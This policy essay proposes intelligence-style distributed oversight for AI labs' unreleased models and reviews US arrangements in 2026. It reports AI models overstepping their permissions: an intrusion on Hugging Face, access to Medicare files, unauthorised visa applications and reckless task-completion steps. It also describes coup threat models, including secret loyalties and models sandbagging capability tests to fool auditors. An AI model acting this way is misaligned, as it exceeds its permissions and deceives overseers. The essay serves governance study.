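# Intelligence oversight as a model for overseeing frontier AI labs

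## What is an unreleased AI system, and what is intelligence oversight?

Intelligence oversight lets a small number of outsiders check on secret government activity without making it public. In the United States, the overseers include members of Congress, inspectors inside the agencies, an independent board and a court that sits in secret. Most of the system dates from the late 1970s, after a Senate inquiry found that the intelligence agencies had spied on Americans for decades.

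A frontier AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and some models never reach customers. An unreleased AI system is a model that the public cannot use, though its developer may already be using it internally. Outsiders mostly cannot tell how capable it is or what the staff do with it. As with spy agencies before them, oversight is difficult because the developers have real reasons for secrecy, but the same secrecy hides misuse.

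### From training to release

To build a model, a company trains a neural network on an enormous amount of text and other data, using thousands of specialised chips, then trains it further by rewarding it for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different precautions for each. During research, the model stays in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the same post, adds that OpenAI now keeps its frontier training environments off the live internet. In internal deployment, staff can give the model access to the wider internet and the company's Slack channels, code and internal infrastructure, and OpenAI relies more on live monitoring and on alignment, the effort to make a model do what its developers intend. In external deployment,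 which most people call release, customers use the model through an app or a metered connection.

The boundary between research and internal deployment is blurry. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, count a system as internally deployed when it does useful work only inside the organisation that built it. But they point out that staff can gradually come to rely on an experimental model without any single moment of deployment. The model also keeps changing afterwards. Engineers may train it further on the company's own code, connect it to other AI systems, or split it into variants for different jobs. A rule that requires labs to give notice before deployment therefore depends on a deployment date that may not exist.

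The time an AI system spends inside a lab before release varies a lot. GPT-4 spent about six months inside OpenAI before its launch in March 2023. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this period has since shortened. It cites three weeks of outside testing for GPT-5, but notes that OpenAI may have tested the model internally for longer. Its most precisely dated example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had an early version on 24 February 2026, and the public heard of it six weeks later, on 7 April. Even then, Anthropic gave it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself.

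Withholding models like this may become normal. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen anonymous sources, who say both companies have internal models far more powerful than anything they have released. Outsiders cannot independently measure that gap. Some employees now argue for keeping future frontier models internal permanently, and others for not training them at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is hard to dispute, since Mills also attributes the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face to unreleased models.

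Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, and Kwon and Casper use the same definition. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject the word "exclusively". They include any model that a lab uses for tasks that shape its own research or infrastructure, such as generating training data or evaluating other models, even if customers can buy the same model. The wider definition seems more useful to an overseer. A lab could sell a model to the public and also run it internally with its refusals switched off and permission to edit the training code, and the overseer would need to watch the internal use.

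### What insiders can do that customers cannot

Much of what follows is informed guesswork. Stix and colleagues say repeatedly that they have little public evidence about how labs run their internal systems, and they describe what insiders could plausibly do. Later disclosures support parts of their account.

The simplest difference is in who controls the instructions. A language model normally receives a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's request that sets the model's role and rules. Customers mostly use the model under instructions the company has written, but an employee with the right permissions may be able to rewrite them. As an obvious example of misuse, Stix and colleagues describe an employee who tells the system to always act in that employee's own interest. They also recall that in early 2025 the system prompt of xAI's public model Grok 3 for a time included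 an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users noticed the instruction, but an internal system would have had no outside users to notice the same edit.

Insiders can also work with the safeguards off. Companies train released models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them, but their researchers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. One legitimate reason is that safety teams cannot measure a dangerous capability if the model refuses the requests that would reveal it. Delaney and colleagues describe how Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a virology trial to learn how much the raw model would help someone working with viruses. The trial compared people who had its help with people who had an older model or no AI. A flat ban on such versions would hinder this kind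 of testing, so the practical questions are who may use them and who checks how they are used.

An internal system may also have broader permissions and more computing power than the version customers use. A customer's chatbot cannot change the developer's production systems. An internal research system, Kwon and Casper note, might read the company's private code, write to experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. It might also use the large clusters of chips that labs give their staff for training and running models, whereas customers pay for metered use. With enough chips, an insider can run many copies at once. Labs do seem to give models more freedom as they improve. Anthropic reports in its *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) that it used the model broadly, often with wider permissions and less frequent human involvement than earlier models, because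 the model had proved so reliable. The company acknowledges in the same passage that on rare occasions the model took reckless steps to finish a difficult task.

The most valuable use for all that computing power may be AI research itself, which could widen the gap between what a lab has and what the public has seen. Stix and colleagues illustrate the possible scale with assumed numbers. Suppose algorithms improve so that each year the same result takes a third of the computing it took the year before. Efficiency after *t* years is then *E*₀ × 3^*t*, where *E*₀ is the starting level. Now suppose an internal AI system triples the yearly factor, from 3 to 9. A year's worth of the old progress then arrives when 9^*t* = 3, at *t* = ½, or six months, so tripling the yearly factor only doubles the speed of progress. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic put the average productivity gain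 of its staff from Mythos Preview at fourfold. That is a company's account of its own workforce, and a fourfold gain for individuals need not mean research that runs four times as fast.

Stix and colleagues imagine a lab opening a new system to the whole company, to selected teams, or to a few leaders. Narrow access makes it less likely that an employee will leak or misuse the model, but it also leaves fewer colleagues who could notice if the leaders misused it.

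Kwon and Casper observe that releasing an AI system brings scrutiny largely as a side effect, because users complain, researchers probe the product, journalists write about it and rivals compare it with their own. A system used only inside the company gets none of this scrutiny. Outsiders learn only what the company decides to tell them, apart from leaks and the summaries that a few recent laws require.

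### Secrets that need watching

Governments have faced the same difficulty for much longer. A covert action is an operation abroad in which a government intends to hide its role. If a newspaper prints the plan, the operation fails and people may die. So the ordinary checks on power, such as open debate, public trials and elections fought over the facts, do not work well on covert action. But secrecy works equally well for an official who uses the same tools against a political opponent or wants to hide a failure.

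Intelligence oversight is a compromise between full publication, which would end the secret activity, and simply trusting the agency, which would leave abuse unchecked. A few people outside the chain of command get to see the secrets on condition that they keep them. But these overseers depend on the agency for much of what they know, and they often cannot tell the public when they find something wrong.

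Researchers who study AI labs propose much the same compromise. Charnock and colleagues accept that full disclosure would do harm. Figures on how much computing power a lab devotes to internal models could push competitors to race, and details of its safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model get around them. They propose that labs publish summaries and give the sensitive material privately to regulators and trusted third parties. Delaney and colleagues likewise want reports on insider threats to go to regulators in a confidential annex. The parallel with intelligence oversight has a major flaw, because a lab is a private company, while the CIA is part of the government that oversees it.

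### The Church Committee and what followed

Until the mid-1970s, Congress left oversight of intelligence to a few small subcommittees, whose members asked few questions. Senator Leverett Saltonstall, who sat on two of them, told the Senate in 1956 that the members' own reluctance to hear some things was a bigger obstacle than the CIA's reluctance to talk.

In December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had spied on the domestic antiwar movement. The next month the Senate set up an investigating committee under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. Its final report, in 1976, described abuses under presidents of both parties. The CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters over twenty years. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, had obtained millions of private telegrams through a secret arrangement with three telegraph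 companies. The FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King Jr. as a public figure, and had mailed him an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself. Lyndon Johnson had asked the FBI for file checks on his critics and on the staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in the 1964 election. In Johnson's case a secret agency was serving the president's own circle, which was acting as a faction, meaning a group with a common interest in using or hiding a capability. The risk of this happening is a large part of the case for having several overseers who answer to different people.

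The Senate created its permanent Select Committee on Intelligence in May 1976, and the House created its own in July 1977. Presidents had long ordered wiretaps on national security grounds without asking a judge. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 made the government apply to a new secret court, the FISA court, before it could wiretap foreign agents inside the United States.

The 1980 notification law came out of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013), Jimmy Carter didn't tell the intelligence committees about the mission until it was over. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, saw this as a sign of distrust and suggested that presidents could tell fewer members, so that somebody in Congress would know. Under the resulting system, a president who approves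 a covert action must report a finding to both committees, normally before the operation begins. A finding is a written determination that the operation is necessary. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only the Gang of Eight, made up of the party leaders of both chambers and the senior member of each party on both intelligence committees. Senator Howard Baker secured a provision making clear that Congress has no power to approve or veto an operation.

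In 1978, Congress gave a dozen federal departments and agencies inspectors general, who audit and investigate an agency from inside. It left out the CIA, whose director continued to choose the agency's inspector. That changed in 1989, after the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran, passed some of the money to rebels in Nicaragua and hid this from the committees. The president now nominates the CIA's inspector general and the Senate votes on the nomination. The inspector general reports to Congress as well as to the director. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a five-member bipartisan body, came last. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 had recommended a similar body to review how counterterrorism programmes affected civil liberties. Congress created the board inside the president's office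 in 2004 and made it an independent agency in 2007.

Congress built intelligence oversight piece by piece, mostly after particular scandals or failures, which helps explain why the powers are so uneven. Some bodies have reporting power, the right to report their findings to another body or the public without anyone's consent. Far fewer have blocking power, the right to stop an activity or withhold an approval it needs.

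| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | Can it report or block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | Party leaders in each chamber | Covert action findings and most other intelligence activity | Can report to their chamber; no veto, but influence over money |
| Gang of Eight | Nobody; the seats come with leadership posts | Covert actions the president thinks too sensitive for the full committees | Can raise concerns with the president; no veto |
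| Inspector general | The president with Senate consent, at the CIA and NSA | The agency's records and staff | Reports to the agency head and Congress; cannot block |
| PCLOB | The president with Senate consent; at most three of five members from one party | Counterterrorism programmes, including classified records | Reports to the president and Congress; cannot block |
| FISA court | The Chief Justice, from sitting federal judges | The surveillance requests the government brings to it | Can refuse a request; publishes little |

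## Why let several bodies see into unreleased AI systems?

The bodies that oversee American intelligence answer to different people, mostly because Congress added them one at a time. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives a reason to design AI oversight that way. It argues that the people most likely to try to use advanced AI to seize control of a country, alone or in a small group, are the leaders of AI labs, heads of state and military officials. The last two belong to the government that would normally oversee the labs, so government oversight alone doesn't solve the problem.

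The argument has four steps, though Forethought leaves the third mostly implicit:

1. Exclusive access to very capable AI would help a small group seize power.
2. Other people cannot resist a capability they don't know about.
3. A faction can capture a single overseer, so that the overseer serves the faction it should check.
4. Labs should therefore share information, and sometimes the use of their models, with employees, executive officials, legislators from all major parties and expert bodies.

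### Exclusive access

A coup needs soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to keep working, and any of them can refuse or warn someone. Forethought worries that AI could do their work without refusing. A small group with far better AI than everyone else might hack a military's autonomous weapons, or design and build its own weapons with no human workers to blow the whistle. It might also use the AI as a political strategist to win elections and find gaps in the constitution. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening, so the group would not have to overpower a whole army.

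All of this depends on exclusive access, because rivals with equally good AI could keep the group in check. Forethought expects access to narrow both across labs and within them. The number of leading labs may shrink as training costs rise, as the first lab to automate its research pulls ahead, or as a government merges projects for security. A lab might also keep its most dangerous capabilities from ordinary staff while the chief executive demands unrestricted use, citing productivity or legal risk. Once AI does most of the research, the lab may no longer need many human researchers who would notice this.

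This premise is plausible but unproven. Forethought itself wrote in April 2025 that AI was too limited to help much with a coup. Claude Mythos Preview has since made a coup by hacking seem less far-fetched, but such a coup would also require a military that relies on autonomous machines for much of its force.

The case for oversight can rest on abuses that require far less capable AI than a coup would. Lyndon Johnson's file checks on his critics gave him an unfair advantage without threatening to overthrow the government. A president or a lab's executives could similarly use an unreleased model against journalists, competitors or an election opponent.

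### Hidden capabilities

When Forethought published its report, no rule required labs to disclose what their internal models could do. Forethought also describes how leaders could fool outsiders who do get to inspect the models. They could give a model a secret loyalty, meaning that it appears to serve the institution while working for the leaders, and then tell it to do badly on tests of dangerous skills.

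The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how little outsiders can work out for themselves. *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), a press release from the office of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, notes that it took several days to identify an OpenAI model as the intruder. The model had acted without human instruction. If people had planned the attack and tried to hide it, it would presumably have been harder to trace.

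Defenders may need to use strong AI as well as know that it exists, which is why Forethought wants labs to share some capabilities along with the information. According to a U.S. Senate (2026) letter on access to AI models, the victim of that breach had to use a Chinese model in its investigation because American models' refusals hindered the forensic work.

### One overseer is easy to capture

*Corporations and Regulators*, from the New England Complex Systems Institute, predicts regulatory capture wherever it suits both the regulator and the companies. The prediction follows from the assumption that both sides are economically rational, and it doesn't show how often capture happens. But a shared interest is easy to see here, since a government may want a lab's best models for its own purposes and the lab may want light supervision in return.

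*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models regulators who don't serve the public and may strike side deals with the firm they regulate. Dividing the tasks and the monitoring among several regulators left each with less discretion to abuse, and competition between them made collusion easier to prevent. The result held in several versions of the model, as long as the regulators offered only deals that the firm would accept whatever its private circumstances. The model supports the general idea of splitting oversight more than it supports distributed oversight in particular, because its regulators divide the monitoring between them, whereas in distributed oversight several bodies chosen and removable by different people all see into the same secret activity.

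A single overseer can also be hard for outsiders to check. In August 2026 Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, and four other Senate Democrats complained about the Trump administration's reviews of new AI models. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), a press release from Warner's office, calls the reviews unpredictable and their standards opaque. The senators belong to the opposition party, and their complaint is not evidence that anyone has captured the reviewers. But people outside the process would have trouble telling if someone had.

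### Who should see what

Forethought would ideally have labs publish everything. Where that would endanger national security, enable misuse or give away trade secrets, it wants them to inform several trusted groups:

- a significant number of the lab's own employees
- officials in the executive branch
- legislators, including several people from every major party
- expert bodies, such as government AI safety institutes and independent auditors.

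These groups should learn what the lab's models can do, including models it uses only internally. They should also learn who is using the models, for what, and with how much computing power. The lab should tell them what it trained the models to do and how it guards against a coup. Auditors need deep enough access to check that the information is accurate and that the lab has redacted only what it should, because legislators with no technical training would otherwise have to take the lab's word for it.

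Letting people use a model is riskier than telling them about it, so Forethought varies who gets to use each model according to what it can do.

| Capability | Who should be able to use it, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Military research and weapons | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing the work |
| Hacking and cyber defence | First the people who secure critical systems, especially in labs and the military; others later |
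| AI research | Employees and auditors, so that nobody can plant a loyalty the others cannot detect |
| Political and other strategy | The public, if possible; otherwise employees, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

Employees may be the most useful group on the list, because they see the work as it happens instead of relying on a summary, but they are also easy to exclude. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes a reported federal plan for reviewing frontier models over 30 days. The model would be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limited access for employees. The logs fit Forethought's advice well, but the limits on employees could backfire if senior executives and a few officials kept their own access.

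### Leaks, theft and delay

Giving more people access raises the chance of a leak, but the harm depends on what leaks. A summary of a model's hacking skills may embarrass the lab or encourage a competitor, whereas the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) would let a thief run it. Most overseers never need the weights because they can read reports. The few who need to test the model can use it over a connection that records what they do.

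If the lab runs that connection, it could show auditors a less dangerous model than the one its executives use. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model straight after training and storing it in several safe places, so that people can detect tampering. Auditors could also use the fingerprint to check which model they had been given.

Outsiders may also steal or corrupt a model. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the post that announced the Forethought report on the forum LessWrong, feared hackers as much as leaders. A hacker could impersonate an insider or secretly alter the training code, even if the inside group were small and trustworthy. This is a good argument for strong security, but it doesn't favour a small group over a large one. With very few insiders, there may be nobody else able to notice the impostor.

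Oversight also takes time and money. Forethought concedes that many of its security measures would slow researchers down, and that a court could later demand the logs as evidence against the company. It hopes that labs will develop less burdensome versions early, so that executives have less excuse to drop them later. The burden seems much heavier when an overseer can stop the work than when it can only look. The Senate letter warns that if the government can suddenly cut off American models through a closed process, customers may switch to Chinese ones. It mentions that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the administration suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. The worry is reasonable, though a share price is weak evidence of what customers will do.

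Another LessWrong commenter raised a more cynical objection, that leaders who take the danger seriously may just install their own allies as the supervisors. The reply was that such a leader is unlikely to end up in control, because allies fall out, and would do better to join everyone else in preventing a coup. Forethought similarly argues that everybody has an interest in safeguards as long as nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. But real presidents and chief executives know what position they are in. The commenter also pointed out that the superpowers kept installing friendly dictators during the Cold War, even though those dictators' loyalty was doubtful. Leaders may not follow the strategy that would serve them best, so an oversight system should not rely on them doing so.

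### When more overseers means less attention

When several bodies oversee a lab, each can assume that another is reading the file. The closest research is about guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warned that adding guards can increase the risk it is meant to reduce, for three reasons: one failure may disable all the guards (common-mode error), guards may leave the work to each other (social shirking), and people who feel well protected may take more risks (overcompensation). In *How a System Backfires* (2008), Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three reasons.

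Estimates of how much shirking matters depend heavily on the assumptions. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004) uses an example from Sagan in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If each of *n* guards stops an attack with probability *e*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. That gives 84% for two guards, 76% for four and 0% for six. Bunn then tries a milder assumption, in which each extra guard makes the others 5% less effective than they were, and four guards succeed about 98% of the time. He notes that no public data show which assumption is right.

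Larger groups have advantages too. A site with enough guards can require two people at any critical task, so that no single insider can cause a catastrophe. Bunn observes that one traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a disaster, but one among twenty probably isn't. Forethought similarly suggests that labs could require several people to approve any use of a model without safeguards.

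Bunn also suggests measuring the problem with mock attacks. An AI lab's overseers could similarly plant a fake irregularity in the usage logs and count how many overseers report it.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose four bodies can see into the same lab, and a faction that wants to keep them all quiet about something has a 30% chance of capturing any one of them. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

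If any one body may report what it has found, the faction must capture all four. If it has a 30% chance of capturing each body, independently of the others, its chance of capturing all four is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. But one event might let it capture all four, such as an election that gives one party control of every appointment. If that event has a 20% chance of happening, and the captures are otherwise independent, the faction's chance of success is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3⁴, or about 21%.

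If all four must agree before anyone acts, the faction needs to capture only one, and its chance of doing so is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If two must agree, its chance falls in between.

| Rule for reporting | Bodies the faction must capture | If captures are independent | With a 20% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may report | Four | 0.8% | 21% |
| Two must agree | Three | 8% | 27% |
| All four must agree | One | 76% | 81% |

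Adding the common cause also raises each body's own chance of capture from 30% to 44%. If we keep the common cause but hold each body's chance at 30%, the faction's chance of success under the any-one rule is still 20%. So nearly all of the damage comes from the four bodies being captured together.

The any-one rule also assumes that an uncaptured body always notices the problem and reports it. If each uncaptured body does so only half the time, because it leaves the reading to the others, and captures are independent, the chance that nobody reports is (1 − 0.7 × 0.5)⁴, or 18%. That is far worse than 0.8%, but still better than the 30% for one fully attentive overseer. Four bodies do worse than that single overseer only if each uncaptured body notices and reports the problem less than about 37% of the time.

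Adding readers also makes a leak more likely. If each reader has a 2% chance of leaking over some period, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^*n*, where *n* is the number of readers. That is 15% for 8 readers, the size of the Gang of Eight, and 55% for 40. If each body has two readers, going from four bodies to eight raises the chance of a leak from 15% to 28%. With the common cause in place, it lowers the chance that the faction silences everyone only from 20.6% to 20.0%. Halving the chance of the common cause to 10%, with the original four bodies, lowers it to about 11% without adding readers. After the first few overseers, it seems much better to make them independent of each other than to add more.

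If any one of the four bodies can stop a dangerous project, a faction that wants the project to go ahead has to capture all of them. But a faction that wants to stop a lab for its own reasons, perhaps to punish a company that has displeased the president, needs only one, and has a 76% chance of capturing at least one. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, would let the executive branch temporarily restrict a model but require it to disclose any attempt to do so. Courts would review the restriction, and Congress might be able to override it. One body could then act quickly, and others could undo an abusive decision.

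### Six tests for an overseer

The calculation depends on how easily a faction can capture each body, whether it can capture several at once, and what an honest body may do once it finds something. Six questions help assess these factors for a real overseer.

1. **Who appoints it?** If one person or party fills every seat, a single election can capture all the overseers. This is the most obvious common cause, and the reason Forethought asks for legislators from all major parties.
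2. **Who can remove it?** An overseer may start out independent and still go quiet if the faction it checks can dismiss it. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could strip away many safeguards, and puts some of its hope in other powerful people who would lose out and resist.
3. **Where does its information come from?** Four honest bodies that read the same false summary will all be wrong together. The same goes for four auditors who run the same test on a model that is underperforming on purpose. At least one of them needs its own way in, such as raw logs, training data or employees willing to talk.
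4. **Who pays for it?** An auditor who depends on the lab for next year's contract shares an interest with the lab. A public body can have the same trouble with whoever sets its budget.
5. **Who may speak?** In the example, changing this rule alone moves the faction's chance from 0.8% to 76%. It matters whether an overseer, or a single dissenting member of one, can go to another body or the public without permission. Forethought adds protected channels for whistleblowers in case the formal routes fail.
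6. **Who can block?** An overseer that can only report depends on somebody else to act. One that can block is more useful against a dangerous project, but also more valuable to capture, so it matters who can reverse its decisions and how quickly.

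## Who can see into unreleased AI systems in the United States now?

As of December 2026, outsiders usually need the developer's permission to see an unreleased American AI model. Federal review of new models is voluntary. Members of Congress rely mostly on briefings. Labs have promised outside evaluations and audits, but they will choose what the evaluators and auditors see. A few states have passed laws that require some disclosure, but more about safety plans, incidents and compliance than about the models themselves.

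| Outsider | What they can learn | By what right |
|---|---|---|
| Federal testers | How a model performs, from up to 30 days of access | The lab's consent |
| Selected business partners | What they find by using the model | An agreement with the lab |
| Congressional committees | What labs and agencies tell them | Mostly invitation, though a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents |
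| Outside evaluators and auditors | What the lab shows them | The lab's promise |
| California officials | Critical safety incidents | State law |

### Thirty days for the government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order told agencies to write a framework that lets developers give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licences or permits, so a developer can decline to give access.

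Part of the process is deliberately secret. At a hearing two days after Trump signed the order, Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, said it requires three cabinet secretaries to develop a classified way of measuring how well models can hack (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). He also said that about fifty large companies had received a model judged too dangerous for public release, evidently Claude Mythos Preview. So dozens of businesses were using that model before the government had any general arrangement for examining new ones.

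The 30 days are counted back from when a lab first shares a model with outsiders, and staff may have been using it long before then. A full review of Mythos Preview before its April announcement would have begun only 12 days after Anthropic's staff got the model. The same review of GPT-4 would have missed about the first five months of internal use. If a lab never shares a model with outsiders, there is no date to count back from, and under the reported terms the government might never see it.

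The White House met its own deadline of 1 August for the framework. It then refused to disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model only because Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, mentioned it in an interview.

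A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework, which the big companies had already read but most open-source developers had not (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). In October two Democratic senators asked how much influence the industry had over the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

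There is a reasonable case for hiding the test questions, because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass. It is less clear why it would be dangerous to tell the public which officials run the reviews or what they do when a model performs badly.

### A small testing centre near the White House

The federal body that assesses new AI models is a division of the Commerce Department with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the administration has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The full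 text, in HeadTopics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, attributes this to two former officials who spoke anonymously.

Some critics worry that the White House could change or tone down the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The report contains no evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders would struggle to detect a change because the centre has stopped publishing its research. Its leadership is also unstable. In April a new director lost the job within days, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now filling in.

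The centre does poorly on two of the six tests from the previous section, removal and who may speak. It may still do good technical work, but a president who wanted to hide what a model could do, perhaps because his own officials were using it, would have little to fear from the centre.

### The power to switch a model off

The executive branch has shown that it can stop a model much more easily than Congress can find out why. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The fullest account is in an August letter from Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators, published by the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026).

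For the next eighteen days the department and the company negotiated in private. Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a defined group of trusted partners on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls completely on 30 June. The department never published its original security concern, which was later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a trick that gets a model past its safeguards. On 26 June OpenAI also limited public access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, after talks with the administration.

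The senators accept that the administration may have been responding to a real danger, but they object that it was using authority delegated by Congress without keeping Congress fully informed. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees inside the United States. Such an order could shut out many of the people best placed to notice misuse, just as officials and executives were negotiating over a model.

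### What Congress has asked for

Labs have been willing to talk to Congress. Anthropic and OpenAI each gave a classified briefing to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in April 2026, while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos Preview from the public. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that the briefings covered the new models' hacking abilities and what these meant for infrastructure such as power and water. OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, as well as the White House. Anthropic said it briefed congressional staff regularly.

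These briefings gave Congress some early warning, but the companies were describing their own products. A committee aide called the meetings "proactive engagement", and nothing in the account suggests that staff could test a model or read its usage logs. Members seem to have found a separate session more vivid. It showed how someone might use models with bypassed safeguards to plan a shooting or a bombing. Ogles found it frightening how much of this was available off the shelf. That session covered tools already in circulation and revealed little about what labs had not released.

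After the Commerce order, legislators had to ask the administration for basic facts. The five senators sent their letter on 3 August to three cabinet secretaries, the White House chief of staff and two other officials, with nine questions and a 30-day deadline. They wanted to know, among other things:

- which agencies and officials evaluate models and decide whether to restrict them
- what standards and legal powers they use
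- whether independent experts can take part in the testing
- how a company can appeal
- how the administration records changes to a model that it requests informally, including under threat of a penalty.

The last question matters a lot for the risk that a faction will secretly use a model. An official could ask a lab to change how its model treats some subject or some group of users, and the lab might agree to avoid an export order. If nobody wrote the request down, no later investigator could find it.

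On 14 September Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, China's access to advanced chips and AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported the demand and a warning from Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, that emergency regulation would make the United States lose the race with China. Johnson preferred that Congress meet with the companies' executives.

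Schumer and Warner both belong to the Gang of Eight, the members of Congress whom a president must tell about even the most sensitive covert actions, but they had to ask in public to learn how the government tests AI models.

### How long the people affected wait

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told Australia on 10 September. That was 10 to 14 weeks after the event and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI found out. Most of the delay probably came before OpenAI knew. A legal deadline that starts when a lab discovers an incident would not shorten that part of the delay, which only better monitoring inside the lab would reduce.

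The United States government had a similar experience with Anthropic. During testing, one of the company's models submitted a visa application through a public form on the State Department's website in May, and 19 more in August. Anthropic told the department on 8 October, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). That was more than four months after the first application and five to ten weeks after the others, including the time Anthropic took to notice. The department had processed none of the applications, and a department official said no systems were compromised. The same delay could do far more damage if a model were stealing records or writing malicious code.

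The White House reacted quickly once it learned of the Anthropic breaches. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, wrote on 9 October that the administration now expected AI companies to report security incidents involving their models. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump had announced five days earlier, made the demand. It called reporting a national security obligation and said companies must also repair the damage, but it named no penalty for companies that fail to report.

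It isn't clear that the obligation has any legal force. On 17 October the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, was still discussing how companies should report incidents, and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) described mandatory reporting as something the group was considering. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force proposes in its charter to examine whether the law should require labs to tell the government about breaches, which suggests that the law doesn't already require this.

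Clayton is also the director of national intelligence, so the person who oversees America's spy agencies now coordinates its AI policy. His group has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report to Trump and the White House chief of staff. This arrangement gives one office a wide view of the industry. But if a president's circle wanted to misuse a lab's models, incident reports sent only to the White House would go to the same people who needed oversight.

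### Auditors whom the labs choose

The companies have offered to let in more outsiders. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic also promised to embed outside evaluators, and that Altman pledged to do the same at OpenAI. This is potentially the most useful promise of the year, because an embedded evaluator could watch a model through training and internal use, which a 30-day review before release cannot cover. But the promise is easy to withdraw. According to the Associated Press report, labs can limit what evaluators see or stop using them altogether.

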